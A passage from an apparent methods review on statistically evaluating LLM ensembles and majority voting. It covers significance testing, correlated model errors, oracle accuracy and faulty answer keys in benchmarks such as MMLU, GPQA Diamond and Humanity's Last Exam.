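Repeated runs help more with measuring the difference between two models than with measuring one model's score. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 programming problems and found that repetition could narrow the interval around a model's score by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. For differences between models, Wang found that pairing and averaging reduced the smallest significant difference on HumanEval (164 programming problems) from 11 points to between 2 and 4. The two results are compatible because differences in difficulty between questions cause most of the error in a single score but largely cancel when two similar models answer the same questions.

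Repeating a test of an ensemble means running the whole system again and averaging the scores. Pooling the answers from all runs into one bigger vote would test a different ensemble. Miller also advises against making the sampling less random to reduce noise, since this changes the system being tested. In self-consistency, it would reduce the variation that the vote depends on.

*MARO* (2026), a study of question answering with several cooperating models, both compares systems question by question and generates every configuration's answers three times.

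### Tied votes

Breaking ties at random adds noise. Suppose a four-member vote ends in a two-way tie on 20 GPQA Diamond questions, always between the right answer and a wrong one. Coin tosses would get ten of these right on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2 questions, or 1.1 percentage points. Giving half a mark for each tie, as Ali does, removes this noise. The formula with $b$ and $c$ then no longer applies, but Miller's general formula does.

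Fixed tie-breaking rules avoid the noise but can change the accuracy. In Kaesberg and colleagues' system, tied members discuss for another round, and the first member's answer counts if they are still tied after the fifth. One voting method let members approve any number of answers. It reached no decision in 59% of cases on MMLU, so its score of 43.0%, ten points below that of a simple vote, depends partly on the rule for failed votes.

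### Picking the best of many results

A p-value below 0.05 is weak evidence if the researcher tried many ensembles and reported the best. With ten independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one looks significant is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons.

Choi and colleagues tested nine debate settings and a plain vote on each benchmark. With Qwen2.5-7B on professional medicine, the best of these ten methods answered 222 of the 272 questions correctly, while a single answer averaged 214. In the most favourable case, where the best method corrected eight wrong answers and made no right answers wrong, the p-value is 0.008. Multiplying it by ten to correct for picking the best of ten methods gives 0.08, so the lead over a single answer is not significant.

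For *BioEVAL*'s search through 20,349 groups of five models, the same Bonferroni correction would require a lead of at least 20 questions, even if combining the models turned no correct answers into wrong ones. The best group led by nine questions. The correction is too strict here because the groups share many members, and testing the chosen group on new questions avoids the need for it.

Holm's method is a less strict version that multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applies it to the published MMLU scores of nine models, which allow 36 comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after this correction, although they ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points on 14,042 questions and each would have been significant if tested alone. Pairing the models' answers to each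 question might have made some of these gaps significant, but Chandrahas had only the total scores.

An ensemble paper that reports six benchmarks has a similar problem if it emphasizes the one with the largest gain. Kübler and colleagues offer three solutions. The first adds up the rescued and damaged questions from all benchmarks and runs one McNemar test on the totals, which works best when the effect is similar on every benchmark. The second tests only the largest effect. It tosses a simulated coin for every changed answer on every benchmark, records the highest standardized result, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of simulations whose highest result matches or exceeds the real one. The third, Fisher's method, combines the benchmarks' separate p-values into one and does reasonably well whether the effect is widespread or confined to one benchmark.

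### How many questions a one-point gain needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real gain of a given size. Miller's formula for the number of questions becomes simple for right-or-wrong marking. If a share $f$ of the answers changes between right and wrong and the true gain is $\delta$, a test with 80% power at the 0.05 level needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{f}{\delta^2} \approx 7.8 \times \frac{f}{\delta^2}.$$

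| Answers that change | 1-point gain | 2-point gain | 3-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 980 | 440 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 870 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 1,700 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. An ensemble that rarely differs from its best member needs fewer questions. A pilot run on a few hundred questions gives a rough estimate of $f$.

Read the other way, the formula shows which gains an existing test can detect. The last column assumes that 10% of the answers change.

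| Test | Questions | Six questions, in points | Gain detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Natural Questions (open) | 3,610 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Subset of 300 questions | 300 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| MMLU, formal logic | 126 | 4.8 | 7.9 |

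Most published gains over the best member are between 1 and 3 points, so the last three tests would usually miss them. Repeated runs help somewhat: in Miller's example with 198 questions, ten answers per question reduce the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. His figures are higher than those in the table because he in effect assumes that the two models get different marks on 44% of the questions.

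Small tests also exaggerate the gains they detect. If an ensemble changes 20 answers on GPQA Diamond from wrong to right or right to wrong, at least 15 of them must become right for the result to be significant, which is a gain of 5.1 points. An ensemble with a true gain of 2 points would then reach significance only if its measured gain were more than twice its true gain.

### Significant differences with other causes

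A very low p-value shows that the ensemble would probably also score higher on other questions of the same kind, under the same prompts and marking. It doesn't show that combining models added knowledge or improved reasoning. As the test grows, a gain from a systematic advantage in format, or from a tendency to reproduce errors in the answer key, becomes more statistically significant, just as a real improvement does.

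LLaMA-2-13B's two published PIQA scores, for example, are at least 11 standard errors apart, no matter which questions account for the difference. The difference is significant by this test, even though both scores are for the same model and the cause is probably just the scoring method.

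## Finding where the gain came from and what limits it

Once a gain is too large to be luck, the next step is to find out which answers changed and why. An ensemble can gain because its members know different things, or because combining repeated answers cancels occasional mistakes that its best member could have corrected alone.

### What voting would achieve with independent errors

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematical case for voting in 1785. Suppose three members each answer 70% of two-option questions correctly and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

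$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

Five such members reach 83.7% and nine reach 90.1%. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the accuracy of an odd-numbered group rises with its size and approaches 100% if all voters are independent, equally accurate and right more than half the time. Ali notes that if there are $K$ options and wrong answers are spread evenly, each voter only has to be right more than $1/K$ of the time.

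Real ensembles fall short of this for two reasons. First, their members differ in accuracy, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a majority vote beats the best member. If three independent members score 90%, 60% and 60%, their majority vote scores only 79.2%. Second, the members' errors coincide. If three members with 70% accuracy always fail on the same questions, the vote also scores 70%.

### Rescue and damage in a two-model vote

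Ali's formula for two models separates these effects. Each model answers every question 24 times, and the system pools the answers, usually giving the weaker model's votes less weight. The lift is the pooled vote's accuracy minus that of the stronger model's own 24-answer vote:

$$\text{lift} = \alpha r - \gamma d + \beta z - \kappa c.$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $r$ | Share of questions that only the weaker model gets right (rescue questions) |
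| $d$ | Share that only the stronger model gets right (damage questions) |
| $z$ | Share that both get wrong |
| $c$ | Share that both get right |
| $\alpha$ | Share of the rescue questions that the pooled vote gets right |
| $\gamma$ | Share of the damage questions that the pooled vote gets wrong |
| $\beta$ | Share of the both-wrong questions that the pooled vote gets right |
| $\kappa$ | Share of the both-right questions that the pooled vote gets wrong |

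The first two terms account for nearly all of the gain. Pooling can also correct an answer that both models get wrong, if they prefer different wrong answers. For example, if each model gives the right answer 10 times and a different wrong answer 14 times, the right answer wins with 20 votes against 14 for each wrong one. This is rare. The last term can't lower the score, because an answer that leads in both models' votes also leads when the votes are added together. In Ali's data, the term for these corrections and the last term each averaged less than 0.12 percentage points on every test.

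The size of $r$ depends on how accurate the models are and how much their errors overlap. If the stronger model has accuracy $p$, the weaker has accuracy $q$ and their errors are independent, then $r = q(1-p)$. Ali measures the departure from independence with an adjusted correlation:

$$\phi_{\text{adj}} = \frac{c - pq}{q(1-p)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = q(1-p)(1-\phi_{\text{adj}}).$$

It is 0 when the models' errors are independent and 1 when the weaker model is right only on questions the stronger model also gets right, so the weaker model can't correct any of the stronger model's errors.

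The two strongest models on SuperGPQA were Gemma-4-31B, with 69.0%, and Qwen3.6-27B, with 67.9%. Their adjusted correlation was 0.66, so

$$r = 0.679 \times 0.310 \times 0.34 = 0.072.$$

The other shares follow from the two accuracies:

| | Qwen right | Qwen wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma right** | 60.7% | 8.3% (damage) |
| **Gemma wrong** | 7.2% (rescue) | 23.8% |

If the models' errors had been independent, the rescue questions would have made up 21.0% of the test. A system that always chose the right model would have gained 7.2 points over Gemma. An equal-weight vote gained 1.9 points, about a quarter of that.

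In the same data, more than half of the gain over a single answer came from repeated sampling. Gemma scored 66.1% with one answer and 69.0% with a vote over 24, and adding Qwen's 24 answers raised the score to 70.8%. Comparing the pair with a single Gemma answer would give a gain of 4.7 points, but 2.9 of those points needed only Gemma. The remaining 1.9 points (Ali's figure, calculated before rounding the scores) may partly reflect the use of 48 answers instead of 24, though doubling the number of samples probably adds little at that stage.

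### Which pairs gained

Ali tested ten open-weight models of 20 to 31 billion parameters, which form 45 pairs. The models wrote out their reasoning, and the order of the options changed with each attempt. On four-option questions, the 24 attempts used each possible order once, which removes most of the effect of position bias. The third test, digital forensics, had 98 questions about disk images and recorded network traffic, which the models investigated with software tools over many steps.

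| Test | Questions | Pairs that gained with a 40:60 vote | Two most accurate models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (sample) | 3,000 | 20 of 45 | +1.5 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 11 of 45 | Worse at every weight tried |
| Digital forensics | 98 | 7 of 45 | −0.5 points |

In a 40:60 vote, the weaker model has 40% of the weight. Most pairs did not gain, and on forensics the average pair lost 3.5 points. Forensics should have favoured voting, because Ali counted all correct answers as the same answer but counted wrong answers separately if their wording differed. A real system can't do this because it has no answer key.

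The formula shows why so many pairs lose. The difference in accuracy, $\Delta = p - q$, equals $d - r$, so ignoring the two small terms, a pair gains only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\gamma} > 1 + \frac{\Delta}{r}.$$

For Gemma and Qwen to gain from voting on SuperGPQA, the vote has to be more than 1.15 times as likely to convert a rescue question as to lose a damage question. On forensics, it had to be more than 4.4 times as likely, because Qwen scored 31.1% and Gemma 22.4%, and only 2.6% of the questions were rescue questions. The average pair on SuperGPQA had a ratio of about 2 in a 40:60 vote. At that ratio, a pair gains only if the accuracy gap between its models is no larger than about the share of rescue questions.

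Giving the weaker model less weight can help. On forensics, the same pair gained 1.5 points when Gemma's votes counted between a twelfth and a sixth as much as Qwen's. At that weight, Gemma could break ties but not overrule a clear preference. The gain came from only two questions, and Ali's interval reaches zero. The evidence from SuperGPQA is better. Ali chose each pair's weight on 40% of the questions and tested it on the rest, repeating this 500 times with different splits. The average pair gained 0.51 points with these weights but lost 0.77 with equal weights.

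The largest gains came from weak models. In a 40:60 vote on SuperGPQA, Magistral-Small (47.4%) and MedGemma-27B (46.7%) gained 2.7 points, more than Gemma and Qwen did. The result, about 50%, is 19 points below Gemma alone. A paper can therefore report a large gain over the best member just by building its ensemble from weaker models. Adding a third model raised the highest gain on SuperGPQA from 2.9 to 3.7 points, again in groups that scored below the strongest single model. For the strongest models, a third member added almost nothing because it mostly got the same questions right as the second.

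Running a small vote is a better way to find a promising pair than relying on a correlation. The ordinary correlation between two models' correct answers barely predicted their gain on any of the three tests, partly because a large accuracy gap limits how high the correlation can be. The adjusted version predicted the gain well on SuperGPQA (rank correlation −0.85) but poorly on GPQA Diamond (−0.40). When Ali ranked the SuperGPQA pairs by the gain measured from just two answers per model, the ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the final one.

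### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used published answers from two leaderboards to measure error agreement, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| | HELM (MMLU) | Hugging Face (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Average error agreement | 60% | 42.3% |
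| Expected if wrong choices were random | 33.3% | 12.7% |

Nearly every pair agreed more often than random choice would predict. Models from the same company agreed more, by 2.2 points on HELM and 6.6 on Hugging Face, and so did models with the same architecture. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where agreement was about 5.5 points higher when one of the two models was one standard deviation more accurate. Strong models, the natural choice for an ensemble, are also the most likely to share their remaining errors.

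A few pairs of models were nearly identical. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between them. In a three-member vote, two such models would decide nearly every question, so a tester should check for near-duplicates even among models from different companies.

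The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally tempting. They rarely are, since people who write exam questions include common misconceptions among the options. If a wrong answer on a four-option question goes to one tempting option 75% of the time and to each of the other two 12.5% of the time, two unrelated models agree in

$$0.75^2 + 2 \times 0.125^2 = 59\%$$

of cases, almost exactly the HELM average. High error agreement alone therefore doesn't prove that models have learned their mistakes from the same data or from one another.

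Wrong answer keys also raise error agreement, particularly among accurate models. Suppose 4 questions in 100 have a wrong key and two good models give the true answer to all 4. If both models are marked wrong on the same 10 questions, including these 4, they give the same answer on the 4 and, by chance, on 2 of the other 6, so they agree on 60% of their shared errors. For two weaker models that are both marked wrong on 40 questions, the same 4 keys raise agreement only from 33% to 40%. Wrong keys may therefore partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy, but they can hardly explain the high average across 71 models of very different strength.

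Tieman and Markou use a stricter baseline. For each pair of models, they estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question match, based on the other 36 models in their study. A tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key therefore raises both expected and observed agreement. The baseline helps find unusually similar pairs, but it can't show whether all the models share a misconception, because a shared misconception becomes part of it.

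A vote can't correct an error that most members make, whether the cause is a shared misconception or a wrong answer key. A tester may help with a misconception by adding a different kind of model, but if the key is wrong, a better ensemble will be marked wrong more consistently.

### How many votes the members are worth

The effective number of votes expresses this overlap as a single figure. If $n$ members have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, then

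$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

The formula comes from survey statistics, where people from the same household or town tend to give similar answers. With $\rho = 0.4$, three members count as 1.7 independent votes and nine count as 2.1. Adding more members never raises the count above $1/\rho$, which is 2.5 here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine models from seven families. The models judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. On the main test, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.18 effective votes. Five models were enough to provide about 90% of that.

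| Test | Effective votes | Vote of nine | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, the nine models' vote scored 22 points below the roughly 94% it reached in a simulation where their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

Some of this correlation arises because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose nine members take a two-option test, and their errors on any given question are independent. Each is right 90% of the time on the easy half and 50% of the time on the hard half, so each scores 70% overall. The majority vote gets almost all the easy questions right but only half of the hard ones, so it scores about 75%. Condorcet's calculation, which assumes a 70% chance of being right on every question, gives 90%. The correlation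 between two members is 0.19, which makes the nine equivalent to 3.6 independent votes, although no member has influenced another or learned the same mistake.

Kohli allowed for this by simulating the vote separately at different levels of difficulty. Even with ten levels, difficulty left 66% to 87% of the shortfall unexplained, depending on the test. But the levels were based on how much people disagreed about a question, which may not match how hard it is for language models, so difficulty could explain more of the shortfall than these figures suggest.

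The effective number of votes describes how redundant an ensemble is, but it doesn't predict the gain. It can't replace the number of voters in Condorcet's calculation, because its formula concerns the variance of an average, not the accuracy of a majority. It also uses the ordinary correlation, which in Ali's study had almost no relation to how much a pair gained. Two ensembles with 2.2 effective votes can perform very differently if one has equally good members and the other has one strong member and several weak ones.

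Weak members and correlated errors can together pull a vote below its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a legal exam of 305 four-option questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, while the vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, or 19 fewer correct answers. The models averaged 74.6%. If their errors had been independent, a vote of 15 models at that level would have scored about 98%, so the weaker members would have done no harm. A vote among only the four models above 85% might have done better, but the paper gives no result for smaller groups.

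When models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%. If the 87% is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%.

Manrique and colleagues attribute the common errors to shared misconceptions, but their list of the ten hardest questions suggests other causes too. Two questions referred to a document that the models didn't have, and no choice of ensemble members would have supplied it. One concerned a court ruling from after the models' training, two had "both" or "none" as the correct answer, and one contained an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

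### Choosing members that fail on different questions

If common errors limit the gain, an ensemble might do better with less similar members. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* gives a mathematical version of this argument. It treats each model's result on a question as the sum of a part common to all models and a part of its own, and counts an error when the sum falls below a threshold. With equally accurate members and the best possible way of combining them, the error rate of a very large ensemble approaches

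$$\text{lowest error} = F\!\left(\frac{F^{-1}(1-a)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $a$ is each member's accuracy, $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\rho$ is the correlation between the underlying sums. This correlation is higher than the one between right-or-wrong marks, so it doesn't belong in the formula for effective votes.

On MMLU questions recast as true-or-false statements, $\rho$ was about 0.8 between OpenAI's models and 0.6 to 0.7 between models from different families. If each member is 80% accurate, the formula limits ensemble accuracy to 82.7% at $\rho = 0.8$ and 86.1% at $\rho = 0.6$. Choosing members from different families raises this limit but leaves it far below 100%.

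*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* also tests a selection method that starts with the most accurate model and repeatedly adds the one whose answers provide the most new information about the correct answer, as measured on a separate set of questions. An ensemble of six models chosen this way had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate models. GPT-4.1 alone was wrong on about 15% of the statements, so combining the six most accurate models barely helped, while choosing models with complementary answers reduced the error rate by just under one percentage point.

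A selection rule that penalized similar answers more heavily did worse. It chose GPT-4.1-nano as the third member, although that model ranked twelfth of 13 in accuracy. The better rule chose Kimi K2, which came from another company and was nearly as accurate as the first two members.

Tieman and Markou's method measures diversity without test questions. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a file-compression program. Two replies that share a lot of structure take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. The researchers shuffled the characters in the replies to estimate how much similarity came from length and choice of characters alone, then subtracted that amount. From the 501,942 possible groups of five models, they took the 200 most diverse by this measure.

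In Tieman and Markou's study, the more varied ensembles gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than the less varied ones, a reduction of 1.26 per 100 questions (95% interval 0.35 to 2.17). This is the best reply to the view that models are too alike for voting to help, because the diversity measure came from unrelated prompts and the result covers ten benchmarks. But Tieman and Markou didn't compare each ensemble with its best member, so the result can help in choosing an ensemble but doesn't show whether to use one instead of a single model.

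### What oracle accuracy includes

When voting gives disappointing results, researchers often point to a high oracle accuracy, the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly. It was 98.4% on Colombian law, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively contain the answers but that no voting rule can recover them.

Random guessing produces similar figures. On four-option questions, $n$ independent guessers have an oracle accuracy of

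$$1 - 0.75^n,$$

which is 68.4% for four guessers and 98.7% for 15. Fifteen guessers would therefore have beaten the 15 models on this measure, despite knowing no law at all.

All 15 models answered 95 of the questions correctly, so they were not just guessing. But on 22 questions only one, two or three models were right, fewer than the average of 3.75 expected if all 15 had guessed. Without those questions, the oracle accuracy falls to 91.1%, barely above Gemini's 90.5%. This stricter count may discard real knowledge, since the strongest model is sometimes the only one that knows a rule. One answer per model is not enough to distinguish such cases from lucky guesses.

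Fowler and colleagues use their ten runs per model to correct for luck. Their corrected oracle accuracy is the average, over all questions, of the highest probability that any model has of being right:

$$\text{oracle} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_m P(\text{model } m \text{ is right on question } i).$$

By this definition, four random guessers score 25%, as they should. The reported 99.0% on GPQA Diamond is corrected for guessing. With one answer from each of the 21 models and a perfect judge choosing among them, the uncorrected score was 100.0%. That figure is uninformative because 21 random guessers would score 99.8% on the same measure.

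Fowler and colleagues argue that benchmarks understate what today's models can do together. Across 16 benchmarks, always using the best model for each question would reduce errors by 54% on average, which is a fair estimate of how much a perfect router could gain.

The correction can still count guesses as knowledge. If four models ignore the question and always answer A, B, C and D respectively, then for each question one of them is right in every run, and the corrected oracle accuracy is 100%. Shuffling the options between runs fixes this, because each model is then right on any question only a quarter of the time. A tester can also count a question as known only if some member answers it correctly in, say, at least 18 of 24 shuffled attempts, which a guesser practically never does.

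### Repeated samples and different models

The oracle gap is the oracle accuracy minus the score of a single answer or model. It varies widely on GPQA Diamond. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) reports a gap of 3.0 points from sampling one Qwen model five times per question. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) reports a gap of 27.8 points from running four different models once each.

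| | One model, five samples | Four different models |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison score | 47.6% (first sample) | 51.0% (best model) |
| Oracle accuracy | 50.7% | 78.8% |
| Oracle gap | 3.0 | 27.8 |
| Oracle accuracy of as many guessers | 76.3% | 68.4% |

At first sight, this is strong evidence that different models contain different knowledge, while repeated samples add little. In Hu's experiment, all five sampled answers were the same letter in 87.5% of cases, so a vote could rarely change the result. Voting scored 1.7 points below the first sample alone. A language model that picked one of the five answers did no better, as it corrected 5 wrong answers but replaced 15 right ones with wrong ones.

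However, Hu's small gap may not hold for other set-ups. Hu's model scored 47.6%, while a smaller Qwen model of the same generation scored 84.4% with single answers in Ali's study, where the models reasoned at length. Hu's model may have written little or no reasoning, and longer reasoning gives repeated answers more chances to differ. Hu also stresses that the gap depends on the model and sampling settings as well as the test.

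The large gap between the oracle and the best single model may partly reflect guessing and the token limit. A model with 51% accuracy and three random guessers would have an oracle accuracy of 79.3%, slightly more than the four real models had. The models also had to finish within 4,096 tokens, and Qwen-3 32B ran out on 59.7% of the questions. When another model answers one of those questions correctly, the oracle accuracy rises because that model finished within the limit, even if Qwen would have been right with more tokens. All four models finished on only 71 questions. The best model scored 85.9% on those, so the gap there was at most 14.1 points, but they were probably easier than the rest.

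The token limit's effect is clearer on GSM8K, where the models have to write a number and are unlikely to guess correctly. The oracle gap was 16.9 points with a limit of 256 tokens and 3.5 points with a limit of 4,096. Most of the apparent difference in knowledge at the lower limit came from which model finished in time. A tester can avoid this by raising the limit until few answers are incomplete. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), a study of majority voting on MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA, gave five of its models an initial limit of 8,192 tokens and had a procedure for recovering missing answers.

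The two kinds of oracle gap are also comparable only if both ensembles give the same number of answers per question, both use shuffled options, and both are measured against the same baseline model.

Even a real oracle gap is hard to exploit. Guedes de Souza and Panisson trained a router on mathematics problems and tested it on GPQA Diamond at seven token limits. It averaged 22.9%, against 20.3% for a baseline that used one fixed model at each limit, and they report that it captured 14.1% of the oracle gap. But always using GPT-OSS 20B scored 23.4%.

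## Checking the questions: wrong keys, leaked answers and shortcuts

Gains and oracle gaps can be taken at face value only if the answer key is right and a system can't match it without working out the answer. Many benchmark questions don't meet these conditions. The key may be wrong, a model may have seen the question in training, or the options may give the answer away.

### What experts found in MMLU

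Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, and trace them to their sources where possible. The resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, labels each faulty question with one of five types of error.

| Fault | Typical case |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | It refers to "equation 16", which isn't there |
| Unclear options | A copying error has split one option into two |
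| No correct answer | Someone dropped the right option when cutting five options to four |
| Several correct answers | Two options are synonyms |
| Wrong key | The source gives B and MMLU lists C |

Gema and colleagues found faults in more than 9% of the MMLU questions they sampled, and they estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. In virology, the worst subject, 57 of the 100 sampled questions were faulty, and 33 of those had wrong answer keys.

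At 6.49%, about 911 of the full test's 14,042 questions would be faulty. A one-point gain means answering about 140 more questions correctly. The faulty questions therefore outnumber the extra correct answers from a typical ensemble several times over, although an unclear question may still have an answer most people would pick.

Gema and colleagues also report that model rankings changed when they left out the faulty questions. On virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to joint first. This overstates the change, because it was 16th on a leaderboard of dozens of models but joint first among only ten, where it had been eighth. Only 43 of the virology questions were sound, so the new scores, from 86% to 93%, differ by three questions at most. Wrong keys can't explain why GPT-4's score on human sexuality fell from 91% to 43%, because that would require removing more than 80 of the 100 questions.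 Refusals or a formatting problem seem more likely.

### How wrong keys change a gain

If a share $f$ of the questions is faulty, the reported gain is a weighted average:

$$\text{gain} = (1-f) \times \text{gain on sound questions} + f \times \text{gain on faulty questions}.$$

Wrong keys have little effect on an ensemble's reported gain if the systems have not memorized those keys. Suppose 3% of the keys are wrong, the best member gives the true answer to 85% of all questions and the ensemble to 90%, and errors spread evenly over three wrong options. On the questions with wrong keys, the best member matches the key 5% of the time and the ensemble 3.3%. The reported gain is then 4.8 points instead of 5.

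An ensemble that has memorized the answer keys gains a full point on MMLU if it reproduces 140 wrong keys that its best member doesn't. Gema and colleagues found possible signs of such memorization in professional law and formal logic, where some models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. The law result, at least, may have other explanations. The experts objected that many law questions don't say which country's law applies, but a model that assumes US law will often match the key. A check for memorization is more convincing if it uses only questions with a clearly wrong key and counts how often each system picks the listed answer.

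Fitting an ensemble to a benchmark can have a similar effect. If a tester uses validation questions from the same source as the test to set the members' weights or train a router, the ensemble will favour members that reproduce that source's usual mistakes.

A medical audit supports the view that wrong keys lower scores more than they change comparisons between models. In *From Small to Large*, Claude Opus 5.5 checked the keys of 612 exam questions without seeing any model's answer. A second reviewer tried to defend each key it had faulted, but rejected 125 of them too. Removing these questions raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points and left their order almost unchanged. On 94 questions, every model was marked wrong and at least eight chose the same answer. The reviewer rejected the key for 59 of these. Both a vote of the twelve models and the best single model would be marked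 wrong on those 59, so they don't affect the vote's gain over that model. The audit relied on language models, which may share the tested models' misconceptions, and clinicians still need to review the results.

Wrong keys are also unlikely to explain most of the errors that models share. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) flagged 5.5% of their numerical estimation problems as possibly having wrong keys, and leaving these out changed the models' average error per problem by only 5.3%.

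### The highest honest score

Wrong keys matter more when scores are already high, because they limit how far an ensemble can rise by giving true answers. If a share $f$ of the questions is faulty and a fully informed system matches the key on a share $m$ of those, its score is

$$\text{highest honest score} = 1 - f + f m.$$

The table takes $m$ as zero, except on MMLU-Pro, where the fault is a second correct option and $m$ is one half.

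| Test | Faulty questions | Who judged them | Highest honest score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6.49% | Experts | 93.5% | Over 90% (early 2025) |
| MMLU-Pro | 22% | Language model | 89% | 85.0% (2026) |
| GPQA Diamond | 7 of 198 | Experts | 96.5% | 96.3% (2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text questions) | About 26% | Experts, with help from models | 74% | About 40% (early 2026) |

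These ceilings are approximate. If a perfect system still matched a quarter of MMLU's faulty keys, for example, it would score 95.1%.

The MMLU-Pro figure is the least certain. Wang and colleagues had experts review the test in two rounds, with language models flagging suspicious questions in the second. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) then used a language model to check questions against 19 rules that teachers follow when writing exams. It flagged 22% of MMLU-Pro questions as having an option marked wrong that is actually right, compared with 10% in MMLU. In one question, on how an element's atomic number changes, the key is "zero", but GPT-4-Turbo had added the option "does not change", which means the same. *BenchMarker* probably flags too many questions, because its 10% for MMLU is higher than the experts' 6.49% for all five faults together. The doubling from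 MMLU to MMLU-Pro is better evidence than either figure alone.

Questions with a second correct option also inflate oracle accuracy, because models can split between the two correct answers. In Josef Chen's study, oracle accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 12 points above the best model's 85.0%. If the 22% is right, a router that always chose a correct answer, but had no access to the key, would score only about 89%, leaving two thirds of those 12 points out of reach.

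Models have almost no room left to improve on GPQA Diamond except by matching disputed answers. Experts working on *FindTheFlaws* (2025) disagreed with the question writers on seven of the 198 questions and marked them as unreliable, which leaves 191. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, or 190.7 questions on average. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls it "clearly saturated". Fowler and colleagues estimate that a perfect choice among 21 models would score 99.0%, or 196 questions, at least five of which would have to be among the seven disputed ones.

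The true number of faulty questions in GPQA Diamond could be higher than seven. According to a 2024 post on an NYU website by one of GPQA's makers, experts agreed with the writers on 74% of all the questions collected, after allowing for mistakes the experts admitted. Diamond contains only questions on which the experts agreed, but they may sometimes have agreed for the wrong reason. The post's estimate is that between 74% and 100% of Diamond's questions are sound, probably near the top of that range. Once a system's score exceeds the true percentage, further gains increasingly reflect skill at predicting the question writers' mistakes. Even an honest solver can sometimes do this. One physics question contains two errors, but a physicist who wrote to GPQA's makers could still tell that the listed answer was the right one.

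Humanity's Last Exam has the most faults. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted its 2,500 questions into 668 sound ones, 1,143 that they repaired and 689 that they could not settle. Many of the repairs changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores. GPT-5.2's score rose by 9.95 points on the whole text-only test and by 38.04 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If the rise came only from those questions, they make up 9.95 / 38.04, or about 26%, of the test. Most other models' scores give nearly the same figure. Models still matched the original key on 8% to 20% of these questions, which would put the ceiling on scores under that key at 76% to 79%, but the unsettled questions could lower it.

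Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, and two of the models they tested were Alibaba's Qwen models. They also used several models' answers to help find and repair faults, so some of the rise may come from keys that were changed towards the answers models tend to give. But other reviewers found many faults too. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research organization FutureHouse judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers to be wrong or misleading. The exam's organizers later put the figure at about 18% for a similar set of questions.

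The rate is high partly because the organizers kept questions that leading models failed. When a key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, which helps the question pass this filter. If 5% of 70,000 candidate questions had wrong keys and nearly all of these passed, they would make up about 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that remained, or 27%, before any review. Any test built from questions that models got wrong carries this risk.

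### Checking only the answers that differ

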